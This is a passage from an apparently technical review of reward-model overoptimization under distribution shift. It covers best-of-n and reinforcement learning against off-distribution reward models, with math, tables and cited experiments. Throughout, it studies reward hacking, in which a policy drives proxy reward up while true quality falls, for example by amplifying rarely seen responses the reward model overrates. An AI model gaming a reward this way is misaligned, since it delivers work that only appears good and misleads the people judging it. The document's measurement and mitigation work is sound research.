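The coefficient ρ describes how strongly gold reward increases with proxy reward among ordinary responses, and c bends the relationship downward at high scores. Subtracting 1 from p² makes the reference policy's average gold reward zero.

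Next, suppose that optimization multiplies the probability of each response by e^(λp) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This *exponential tilting* favours high-scoring responses, more strongly as λ grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that it is the exact solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where λ is one divided by the penalty coefficient.

The consequences follow in three steps:

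1. Tilting a standard normal distribution moves its mean from 0 to λ and leaves its spread unchanged. The average proxy reward is therefore λ.
2. The KL divergence between the two distributions is λ²/2, so λ = √2·d.
3. The average of p² is now λ² + 1, so the average gold reward is ρλ − cλ², which equals √2ρd − 2cd².

This is the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling, with α = √2·ρ and β = 2c. Gold reward peaks when λ = ρ/(2c), at a KL divergence of ρ²/(8c²) nats, and the peak value is ρ²/(4c).

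A reward model that starts on-distribution might have ρ = 0.6 and c = 0.1. Gold reward then peaks at 0.9 when λ = 3, or 4.5 nats, which corresponds to n of about 245 by the usual formula for best-of-n. If a shift lowers ρ to 0.4 and raises c to 0.15, the peak falls to 0.27 and moves to 0.89 nats, or n of 5 or 6. A developer who kept the old budget of 4.5 nats would get a gold reward of −0.15, which is worse than with no optimization.

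The average proxy reward at 4.5 nats is 3 in both cases, so the developer couldn't detect the difference by watching that average. Above a certain score, a higher proxy reward means a worse response. The shift lowers that score from 3 standard deviations above the mean, which about 0.1% of the reference policy's responses exceed, to 1.33, which about 9% exceed.

### Signatures of a shift

Different changes in ρ and c leave different marks on the curve:

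| Change | ρ | c | KL at the peak, in nats | Gold reward at the peak | Gold reward at 4.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.10 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both fall by a third | 0.4 | 0.067 | 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Only ρ falls | 0.4 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Only c rises | 0.6 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| ρ falls and c rises | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| ρ becomes negative | −0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | −1.20 |

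An earlier peak means that ρ has fallen relative to c, but its position isn't enough to tell which of them changed. Lowering ρ to 0.4 and raising c to 0.15 each move the peak to 2 nats. A developer could tell the two apart by the initial slope, which depends only on ρ and falls when ρ falls. If both coefficients shrink in proportion, the peak is lower but occurs at the same distance, so the old stopping point is still right.

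A faster fall after the peak indicates a larger c. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports quite different rates of decline for policies trained to satisfy lists of grading criteria and then tested on unfamiliar questions. The medical policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined slowly, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%. The science policy's gold score dropped 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Optimization is measured in training steps and the tasks differ, so the contrast can't be attributed to c alone.

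When ρ is negative, gold reward declines from the first step, so it is best not to optimize at all. The below-chance accuracies in *reWordBench* show that a reward model can rank pairs backwards, but mostly under adversarial alterations. A negative ρ over a whole set of ordinary prompts would be a much more severe failure than any LeVine and colleagues or Hong and colleagues measured. It is easier to imagine a negative ρ on a small class of prompts.

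Averaging over prompts can hide such classes. Suppose half the prompts are familiar and have the original coefficients, while the other half are unfamiliar and have ρ = 0.4 and c = 0.15. With the same λ everywhere, the average curve has ρ = 0.5 and c = 0.125 and peaks at 2 nats, with a gold reward of 0.5. At that point, more optimization could still raise the gold reward on the familiar prompts, but the reward on the unfamiliar ones is already past its peak.

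### Why accuracy does not determine the peak

Pairwise accuracy is a fairly good guide to ρ. If proxy and gold reward are both normally distributed with a correlation of ρ, accuracy is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. This is 70% for ρ = 0.6 and 63% for ρ = 0.4, so the drop in the illustration is about as large as the one LeVine and colleagues measured with both translations. For the 3-billion-parameter model of Hong and colleagues, the same formula implies that ρ falls only from about 0.89 to 0.80. On this evidence, the curve would start about a tenth less steeply when a new set of models writes the responses.

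Accuracy barely depends on c, however. Suppose ρ stays at 0.6, gold reward has unit variance, and whatever the proxy doesn't explain is normal noise. Raising c from 0.10 to 0.15 lowers pairwise accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point, which few test sets could detect. But it lowers the peak from 0.90 to 0.60 and moves it from 4.5 nats to 2. The bend has little effect on responses with ordinary scores, which make up most test pairs, but optimization selects the responses with the highest scores. Two reward models with equal accuracy after a shift could therefore have very different peaks, and the static tests in this literature barely measure c, the more dangerous coefficient.

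### Assumptions behind the illustration

Assuming that p is normally distributed is harmless for best-of-n, because best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces each response's reward with the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. When there are no ties, this share has the same distribution for every reward model and every reference policy, and a further order-preserving transformation makes it standard normal.

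In reinforcement learning, the original scale does matter. If a reward model spreads its scores twice as widely on unfamiliar responses, the same KL penalty results in twice the λ and four times the KL divergence. A shift could then push a policy past its peak without changing ρ or c.

Best-of-n also differs from exponential tilting at the same KL divergence, because it produces fewer extremely high scores. Calculating best-of-n directly with the original coefficients gives a peak of about 0.99 near n = 500, instead of 0.90 near n = 245. With the shifted coefficients, the peak is about 0.36 at n = 8 or 9, and gold reward doesn't fall below its starting value until n is almost 400. The shift still lowers the peak and moves it to a much smaller n, but the values of n in the illustration are only rough.

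The downward bend also comes from assuming that very high scores are misleading, and nothing in the model explains why a reward model would make such errors. The model also implies that proxy reward grows in exact proportion to d, which is only roughly true of the measured curves.

A real shift does not necessarily lower ρ and raise c. In an experiment by LeVine and colleagues, translating the prompts reduced accuracy slightly and improved calibration. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on reinforcement learning and argues that some of them help the policy. A shift might also change the relationship between proxy and gold reward in a way that no quadratic describes, for example by leaving most responses correctly ranked but giving a few bad ones enormous scores.

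For reinforcement learning, the most important assumption is that the relationship between proxy and gold reward stays fixed during optimization. Tilting changes how often the policy gives each response, but responses with a given proxy reward keep the same average gold reward. Policy drift can break this assumption, because the reward model may err on the new responses in ways that no sample from the reference policy would reveal. The coefficients would then change as the policy moved, which may be one reason the reinforcement learning curves follow a different formula.

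## Best-of-n sampling with an off-distribution reward model

Best-of-n sampling draws every candidate from the reference policy, so any mismatch with the reward model's training distribution is initial shift rather than policy drift. Raising n only moves the selected response further into the upper tail of proxy reward.

### Errors among the top-scored responses

Suppose a reward model ranks responses correctly, except that it gives its highest scores to a bad kind of response that the reference policy writes once in 1,000 times. Best-of-n returns such a response whenever one is among the n candidates, which happens 0.4% of the time for n = 4, 6% for n = 64 and 63% for n = 1,000. But only 0.2% of random pairs of responses include one, so the error lowers on-policy accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

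Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that an error affecting only the top-scored fraction δ of responses can change the average gold reward by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of the gold reward. The error therefore has little effect when n is far below 1/δ, but the bound allows a change of nearly the full range when n is far above 1/δ.

An initial shift can add rare errors like these. It can also make the reward model misjudge responses that the reference policy often produces, and these errors do damage at much smaller n.

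### An exact example with five responses

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares the two cases in an example with five possible responses, which is small enough to calculate exactly for every n from 1 to 4,096.

| Response | Probability under the reference policy | Gold reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
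| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates d and e, which are rare. Proxy B is nearly exact except that it overrates a, the worst and most common response.

Under proxy A, best-of-n returns d when at least one candidate is d and none is e. The probability that no candidate is e is 0.995ⁿ, and the probability that no candidate is d or e is 0.96ⁿ, so d wins with probability 0.995ⁿ − 0.96ⁿ. The same calculation for every response gives these averages:

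| n | Proxy A: proxy reward | Proxy A: gold reward | Proxy B: proxy reward | Proxy B: gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With proxy A, gold reward peaks at n = 8. Up to that point, extra candidates mostly cause c to be selected instead of a or b. After that, c is mostly replaced by d or e, and from n = 87 onward the selected response is worse on average than a single random one. With proxy B, gold reward falls from the start, because a second candidate raises the chance that response a is among the candidates from 50% to 75%. This is the negative-ρ case from the earlier illustration.

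Proxy A correctly ranks 94% of random pairs of different responses, while proxy B correctly ranks only 21%. Measuring on-policy accuracy would therefore reveal the problem with proxy B immediately, but would give almost no warning about proxy A.

Proxy B resembles a reward model with an initial shift. If a reward model were trained on this policy's responses, response a would appear in three quarters of the training pairs, and the model would be unlikely to score it so inaccurately. If the training responses came from another policy that never writes a, nothing in training would correct the error. Proxy B ranks the other four responses perfectly, so its accuracy on that other policy's responses would be 100%. The resemblance is not exact, because biased labels could produce the same error without any shift, and a real shift may also cause errors on rare responses.

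### Tail calibration

Gui and colleagues developed a way to look for such errors in real reward models, which they call *tail calibration*. Rank the reference policy's responses to a prompt by proxy reward, and let u be the fraction of responses that score lower than a given one. Let Q(u) be the average gold reward of responses at rank u. The average gold reward of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du,

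where n uⁿ⁻¹ is the probability density of the winner's rank. One more candidate changes this average by

V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the first n candidates all rank below u and the next one ranks above it. This weight is largest at u = n/(n+1), so the benefit of a second candidate depends mostly on whether gold reward rises around the median score, and the benefit of the hundredth depends on whether it rises around the 99th percentile.

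Gold reward can therefore fall as n increases only if Q falls somewhere. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) also has a single peak, and the best n is the first one at which adding another candidate doesn't increase V(n). Under proxy A, Q declines only above the 96th percentile, so several candidates can be useful, whereas under proxy B it declines above the median and the best n is 1.

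Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) earlier used ranks to analyse best-of-n in this way in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They compare best-of-n to an auction, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. They distinguish four possible curves, in which gold reward rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

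Their theorem is too strong, because it rules out any other shape for every bounded gold reward. Suppose the policy also writes a perfect response with probability 1 in 100,000, and proxy A scores it above all the others. Gold reward then rises until n = 8, falls to about 0.11 near n = 1,000 and climbs towards 1 when n reaches the hundreds of thousands. Gui and colleagues prove the correct statement, that V(n) has no more turns than Q.

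The *tail excess* diagnostic is the average gold reward of the responses with the highest proxy rewards minus the average over all responses. If it is negative, the top-scored responses are worse on average than random picks. The result depends on how many responses count as top-scored. Under proxy A, the tail excess is positive for the top eighth of responses, which have an average gold reward of 0.73 compared with 0.31 overall, even though increasing n from 8 to 32 lowers gold reward from 0.68 to 0.49. The top 1% have an average of only 0.25, so using this narrower band gives a negative tail excess and reveals the overoptimization.

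### Errors that turn the tail down

Kwa and colleagues showed that independent errors eventually cancel the gains from selection if they are heavy-tailed, but not if they are light-tailed. Gui and colleagues add an intermediate case, in which errors follow a Laplace distribution and gold reward levels off. They also show that normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than random selection if the errors vary most on bad responses.

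For example, suppose that good responses have a gold reward of 1, bad ones have a gold reward of 0, and the two are equally common. The proxy reward's errors have a standard deviation of 1 on good responses and 1.5 on bad ones. A response with a proxy reward of 2 is then 2.2 times as likely to be good as bad, but one with a proxy reward of 5 is 7.7 times as likely to be bad as good, because the larger errors on bad responses produce most of the very high scores.

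An off-distribution reward model could plausibly meet this condition. Its scores would have to be more erratic on unfamiliar responses than on familiar ones, and the unfamiliar responses would have to be worse. In one simulation with such errors, gold reward peaked at n = 32 and then fell, even though the proxy ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

A stronger correlation between proxy and gold reward delays the fall in gold reward as n grows, but doesn't always prevent it. In simulations with very heavy-tailed errors, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the loss between the peak and n = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of gold reward.

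### Tests on real reward models

Gui and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed only the reward model's input. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition math problems, and Tulu-3 8B, a public reward model, scored the same answers in four formats.

| Input to the reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best n tested | Loss of correctness from the best n to n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
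| Question and answer | 74.1% | 64 | 0.5 points, within the margin of error |
| Answer alone, as the user's message | 58.1% | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Placeholder instead of the question | 69.8% | 96 | 0.8 points, within the margin of error |
| Question from a different problem | 61.3% | 16 | 1.0 point, within the margin of error |

The clear fall disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question and the usual chat format was kept. The missing question therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the unfamiliar format probably contributed. The three other reward models showed no clear fall when they scored answers alone, and none of the four did on easier problems. Only one of the eight answer-only tests produced the predicted failure, but in that test the best n dropped from 64 to 4 with the same policy and answers.

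A broader test covered 13 public reward models on five tasks, with one of four language models generating 32 responses to each prompt. The tail excess of the top four responses was negative in 6 of the 65 combinations, all of them in code generation. With Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at n = 2 and fell by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With four other reward models, correctness was highest at n = 1. One of them was Nemotron-340B, with which correctness fell by 7.6 points by n = 32 despite the reward model's size. The top-scored wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and more likely to parse and to include documentation.

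The same reward model could give its highest scores to better-than-average programs from one policy and worse-than-average programs from another. The programs that Eurus-RM-7B scored highest were correct 13.0 points more often than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, but 12.7 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. Tail excess also changed sign between policies for the other five reward models that had negative values. This is good evidence that tail error depends on the reference policy, although the experiment doesn't show whose programs were closer to the reward models' training data.

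The researchers then measured tail excess on half of the prompts and tested whether it predicted in which cases a cap on n would help on the other half. They report an AUC of 0.983, which is the probability that a case where the cap clearly helped had a worse tail excess than a case where it did not. Ordinary ranking accuracy had an AUC of 0.972, and the difference is within the margin of error. The cap clearly helped in only 9 of the 130 cases, so neither figure is very precise.

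In these data, reward models with tail errors usually had low ordinary accuracy too. The six models with negative tail excess ranked only 39% to 54% of code pairs correctly, so ordinary accuracy was enough to identify them, as it would be for proxy B. However, a pool of 32 responses is too small to measure the top 1% and may have missed rarer errors.

### Coverage and reward error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive guarantees for best-of-n from two quantities, both defined for a single prompt. One is *coverage*, which describes how much probability the reference policy gives to good responses. For a better policy π* that serves as the target, they define

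C = E[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], with y drawn from π*.

If a tenth of the reference policy's answers are correct and π* produces only those answers, in the same relative proportions, then C = 10. A larger C means worse coverage.

The reward error ε is the root mean squared difference between proxy and gold reward over the reference policy's responses. Best-of-n can select a response only if it is among the n candidates, so it can make a response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The mean squared error among selected responses is therefore at most nε², and the average error is at most ε√n.

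For proxy A, ε is 0.126. At n = 8, the limit on the average error is 0.36 and the actual proxy-gold gap is 0.10. At n = 64, the limit is 1.01 and the gap is 0.58.

The main guarantee combines this with the risk of drawing no good response. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once n is large enough relative to C, the shortfall in gold reward compared with π* is at most a constant times

C log(1/ε)/n + ε√n.

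As n grows, the first term shrinks because the candidates are more likely to include a good response, while the second grows because selection favours errors more strongly. Ignoring logarithms, the best n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), and the shortfall at that n is proportional to (Cε²)^(1/3).

Initial shift affects the bound through the reward model's error, ε. Training the reward model on the reference policy's responses reduces ε directly, but if the training responses came from elsewhere, the validation error may be far below ε. If a shift triples ε, the best n under this bound falls by about half and the shortfall roughly doubles. The best n also differs between prompts because C and ε do.

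Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall grows roughly as ε√n, so the danger at large n is not just a weakness of the proof. No method can guarantee a shortfall below ε√C/4 in every case. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes close to this limit when no response is much more over-represented under π* than the average that C describes. That condition holds when answers are either right or wrong. In general, best-of-n may not come close to the limit, but a pessimistic variant can match it up to a constant factor.

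The same researchers' experiments were less alarming than these worst-case results. They used four public reward models to select from 8,192 answers by Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on three sets of questions. In 10 of the 12 combinations of reward model and question set, accuracy was still higher than the reference policy's. Both exceptions involved the smallest reward model, which had 1.4 billion parameters and lowered accuracy by 5.6% on grade-school mathematics. These reward models had probably learned mostly from other models' responses, so initial distribution shift doesn't always make a very large n harmful. Even where accuracy ended above the reference policy's, it may have peaked at a smaller n.

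Best-of-n's efficiency at raising reward for a given KL divergence does not protect it from reward model errors either. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest average reward that any method could reach at a given KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. But the limit applies to the reward being optimized. If the reward model scores the top responses incorrectly, best-of-n selects those responses with very little KL divergence.

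### Choosing n

Because the candidates always come from the same policy, a developer can measure the whole curve before using best-of-n:

1. Sample K responses from the reference policy to each of a set of representative prompts.
2. Score them with the reward model and obtain a gold label for each one.
3. Calculate the average gold reward for every n up to K from the rankings.
4. Choose the n with the highest average and check it on different prompts.

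Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the peak by solving

∫₀¹ Q(u)(1 + n log u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

which is the condition that the slope of V(n) is zero. This works well for a curve with one peak. If Q has several turns, the equation can have several solutions, so it is safer to calculate the whole curve.

Gui and colleagues chose a cap on n using half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. Compared with always using n = 32, the cap raised correctness by 9.2 points for the six combinations with negative tail excess and by an average of 0.9 points across all 65 combinations.

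Another option is to keep n large and make the selection less strict. *Soft best-of-n* picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is its proxy reward and a smaller λ makes the choice more random. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 responses to one prompt, with a proxy that was exact except among the top 5%, where higher scores meant worse responses. From n ≈ 50 onward, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n. In the tests by Gui and colleagues, a version based on ranks gained 9.2 points on the same six combinations, about as much as the caps.

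Both approaches need gold labels, and proxy rewards alone are a poor substitute. When Gui and colleagues used the spread of the highest proxy rewards to predict failures, the AUC was 0.355, worse than random guessing.

A measured curve also doesn't show what happens when n is larger than the pool. An error in the top 0.1% of responses can change the average gold reward by at most 3% of its range at n = 32, but by up to 63% at n = 1,000. A curve that is still rising at n = 32 therefore doesn't justify using n = 1,000. Developers also need to measure the curve again when they change the reference policy, because the same reward model can have a positive tail excess for one policy and a negative one for another.

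## Reinforcement learning against an off-distribution reward model

Best-of-n sampling can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, but reinforcement learning has no such limit. Training can therefore add to any initial distribution shift by producing responses that the reference policy would almost never write.

### How policy drift adds to the initial shift

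Suppose every answer has ten paragraphs, and the reference policy ends each paragraph with a reassuring remark 1% of the time, independently of the others. The reward model adds a small bonus for each remark, and nothing else affects the score. Only about one in 9,000 of the reference policy's answers contains three or more remarks, so a reward model trained on those answers will have been trained on very few examples of this kind.

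Best-of-n with n = 60,000 would usually return an answer with three remarks. An answer with ten remarks has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so no feasible n would produce one. Reinforcement learning can reach ten in small steps. Answers with one remark score above average, so the updates make remarks more common, and answers with two or three remarks then appear often enough for later updates to reinforce them. Once half of all paragraphs end in a remark, about one answer in 1,000 has all ten, and the KL divergence is 16 nats. Once 90% of paragraphs do, 35% of answers have all ten, and the KL divergence is 38 nats.

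An initial shift can set the direction of this drift. If the reward model learned from another model's answers, and none of them contained such remarks, its training data didn't determine the size or sign of the bonus.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model fitted to the reference policy's responses as an *inconsistent* estimate for the updated policy. Even with unlimited data from the reference policy, it would not converge to the reward model that best fits the updated policy's responses, and this error carries over to the policy gradient. The paper proposes retraining the reward model during reinforcement learning.

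The damage from a given error also depends on the KL penalty. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the reward model's influence grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. Suppose the reward model overrates a response by 0.5. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy favours that response by an extra factor of e⁵, or about 148. Halving the coefficient raises the factor to e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

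Training can amplify rare bad responses even when the reward comes from another source. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies distillation in which a student model writes responses and a teacher model's judgement of them serves as the reward. The researchers split the untrained student's responses into ten equal groups by reward. In one setting, the higher-reward groups contained more correct answers, but with Qwen3-4B as the teacher, they contained fewer. Pathological responses were rare at first, but the teacher rated them highly and training made them common. Two larger teachers produced a similar failure. A developer could have found these responses by inspecting the untrained student's highest-reward responses, but that check would miss the answers with ten remarks.

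Drift does not always have this effect. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the policy's answers grew longer without any rise in their reward.

### Five reward models with different training responses

Razin and colleagues tested initial shift by changing only the responses in the reward model's training pairs. Their policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model they had fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. ArmoRM supplied the gold reward. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with responses from other models, and used 33,135 of its examples to train reward models and 8,284 for reinforcement learning.

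They built five training sets, in which 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts had a pair of responses written by the policy. The remaining prompts kept their UltraFeedback responses. ArmoRM labelled all the pairs, and every reward model started from the same fine-tuned policy.

| Prompts with on-policy pairs | On-policy accuracy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
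| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

A developer who chose among these reward models by their accuracy on UltraFeedback would pick the one that was worst at ranking the policy's own responses. On-policy accuracy fell only slightly at first. Using UltraFeedback responses for a quarter of the prompts lowered it by 0.4 points and raised accuracy on UltraFeedback by 10 points.

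The researchers then trained the policy with RLOO for six epochs, sampling two responses per prompt, with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05 and three runs per reward model. They plot the gold reward curves but do not tabulate them. They report that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low on-policy accuracy worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking, in which proxy reward rises without a matching rise in gold reward. With enough training on a proxy, gold reward levelled off sooner than when they trained on it directly, and it could decline.

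### Slow learning and reward hacking

The last column of the table complicates this result. It shows *reward variance*, which is the variance of the reward model's scores across the policy's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Reward variance halved between the first reward model and the last, and low variance slows learning even if the reward model ranks every response correctly.

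With two responses per prompt, RLOO updates the policy in proportion to the difference between the responses' scores. The average squared difference is twice the reward variance, so halving the variance makes a typical update about 30% smaller. If all the responses to a prompt get the same score, the update is zero. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 57% of training groups had almost no usable signal because the policy's eight answers to the question were all right or all wrong.

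Razin and colleagues scaled each reward model so that its scores had a standard deviation of 1 across all prompts and responses. A reward variance of 0.314 therefore means that less than a third of the total variance was between responses to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, and RLOO cancels out those differences.

They also prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. Halving the variance raises this minimum by 26%, although the actual slowdown can be larger.

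A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be slow to train a policy with. In one experiment, such a model was made by dividing the gold reward by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which gave a reward variance of 0.111. Gold reward rose much more slowly in training with this model than with less accurate ones. Best-of-n would have picked the same responses as with the original gold reward, because it uses only the order of the scores.

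More training helps if the reward model only makes learning slow, in which case proxy and gold reward both rise slowly. It may do harm if the reward model ranks responses wrongly, because this can lead to reward hacking, where proxy reward rises quickly while gold reward lags behind.

A rough calculation shows how much each effect might have contributed. Under exponential tilting, the idealized form of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, gold reward initially rises at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward, which is their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations. If the rewards are normally distributed, the on-policy accuracies of 66.0% and 58.7% imply ρ of about 0.48 and 0.27. Gold reward would then rise 60% more slowly with the last reward model than with the first.

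The difference is only 44% when plotted against d. A wider spread of scores speeds up both the gain in gold reward and the policy's movement, so the effect of the spread cancels. Plotting gold reward against KL divergence therefore removes much of the effect of slow learning and leaves the effect of wrong rankings. In Razin and colleagues' plots of this kind, policies trained with the perfectly accurate reward model reached a given gold reward at a much lower KL divergence than those trained with less accurate ones.

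The calculation is only a guide. It implies that training on the gold reward should beat every proxy from the start, but a proxy did better in the first couple of epochs.

Another of their experiments comes closer to holding reward variance constant. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy on the preferred UltraFeedback responses, so that its own responses were more like those in the dataset. Reward variance stayed between 0.685 and 0.755 for all five reward models, while on-policy accuracy fell from 70.2% to 56.7%. They report the same association between low on-policy accuracy and poor teaching in their additional experiments, including this one, so slow learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

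The correlations are less informative. After one epoch with the 2.8-billion-parameter policy, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and 0.83 with the gain in gold reward, while on-policy accuracy had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain in gold reward. But these figures cover only six reward models, one of which is the artificial model with perfect accuracy and very low variance. In the experiment where variance was nearly constant, its correlation with gold reward fell to 0.26.

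### Public reward models

Razin and colleagues also trained policies for two epochs against public reward models. Two of these reward models had almost the same accuracy on UltraFeedback responses but different accuracy on the policies' own responses.

| Policy | Reward model | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | On-policy accuracy | Reward variance | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
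| Pythia-1B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 80.2% | 70.0% | 0.405 | 0.322 | 0.176 |
| Pythia-1B | RM-Gemma-2B | 80.0% | 63.9% | 0.549 | 0.474 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 80.2% | 72.0% | 0.419 | 0.331 | 0.140 |
| Pythia-2.8B | RM-Gemma-2B | 80.0% | 64.3% | 0.540 | 0.583 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 80.2% | 71.6% | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.280 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Gemma-2B | 80.0% | 67.6% | 0.644 | 0.898 | 0.274 |

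RM-Gemma-2B had higher variance than GRM-Gemma-2-2B, and proxy reward rose faster with it for every policy. Slow learning therefore can't explain why both Pythia policies gained about a third less gold reward with RM-Gemma-2B. The Llama policy gained almost the same amount of gold reward with both reward models, but its proxy reward rose much more with RM-Gemma-2B.

The reward models have different training histories, so the comparison doesn't isolate distribution shift. RM-Gemma-2B also scores much lower on RewardBench, at 65.4 compared with 88.4. A developer who looked only at the UltraFeedback accuracies would have missed the difference between the models, but on-policy accuracy or RewardBench would have revealed it.

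The best reward model also depended on the policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the largest gain in gold reward for the Llama policy in the table, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B did best for the instruction-tuned version of that policy.

On-policy accuracy is also limited because it counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes accuracy measures that account for how much each error harms policy-gradient training. Across three families of language models, these measures usually predicted performance after reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

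### Reward models that do not match the policy

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n in a larger experiment. Their paper, *REWARDBENCH 2*, introduced a harder reward model benchmark and tested whether its scores predict how useful a reward model is. For best-of-n, they used 113 reward models to select from 16 responses by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model. The benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average result on seven tasks.

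They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO and averaged the results over nine tasks. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1. Nine of the reward models were reasonably good and matched the policy, meaning that they started from a Tulu model and their training data included the prompts used for PPO. Training with these raised the policy's score to between 59.5 and 60.7. Their benchmark scores varied much more, from 49.8 to 68.7, so among these nine, a reward model's benchmark score had little bearing on how well the policy performed.

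Reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did much worse in PPO, even though they had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were the best at selecting responses. The reward models below were all trained for one epoch at the same learning rate. Where a cell has two numbers, they come from two reward models, in the same order across the row.

| Starting model | Preference data | Benchmark | Best of 16 | PPO |
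|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0, 59.1 | 53.6, 53.0 | 59.5, 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9, 71.9 | 56.4, 55.7 | 54.5, 55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

Changing the starting model raised the benchmark and best-of-n scores but lowered the PPO score by 3 to 6 points. This isn't strictly distribution shift, since the Llama-based reward models trained on the same pairs as the Tulu-based ones. The starting model may affect how a reward model generalizes from those pairs. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models rank responses written by the model they started from slightly higher than other reward models do.

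The Skywork row is closer to an initial shift. PPO used prompts from the Tulu preference data, so a reward model trained only on the Skywork data had learned from different prompts. But the Tulu data also includes responses by Tulu 3 8B SFT, so training only on Skywork data removed on-policy responses too, and it may have changed the labels. The two Skywork-only reward models scored 57.0 and 58.5 in PPO. They also did poorly in best-of-n, scoring 50.0 and 49.2, despite benchmark scores above 65. The benchmark still tracked best-of-n for the Llama-based reward models, but not for these two.

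It is tempting to conclude that best-of-n tolerates a mismatch that PPO doesn't. But the experiment was not a controlled comparison of the two methods:

- The best of 16 responses is only about 1.8 nats from the reference policy. Malik and colleagues give no KL divergence for the PPO policies, which may have moved much farther, and a larger n might have revealed problems in best-of-n too.
- The two averages cover different sets of tasks.
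- For PPO, they report the best checkpoint across several settings. A low score therefore reflects a low peak and says nothing about how quickly performance fell afterwards.
- They don't plot proxy and gold reward, so the low scores could come from slow learning, wrong rankings or both. The gap remained when they lowered the KL penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325, which makes an overly strong penalty a less likely cause.

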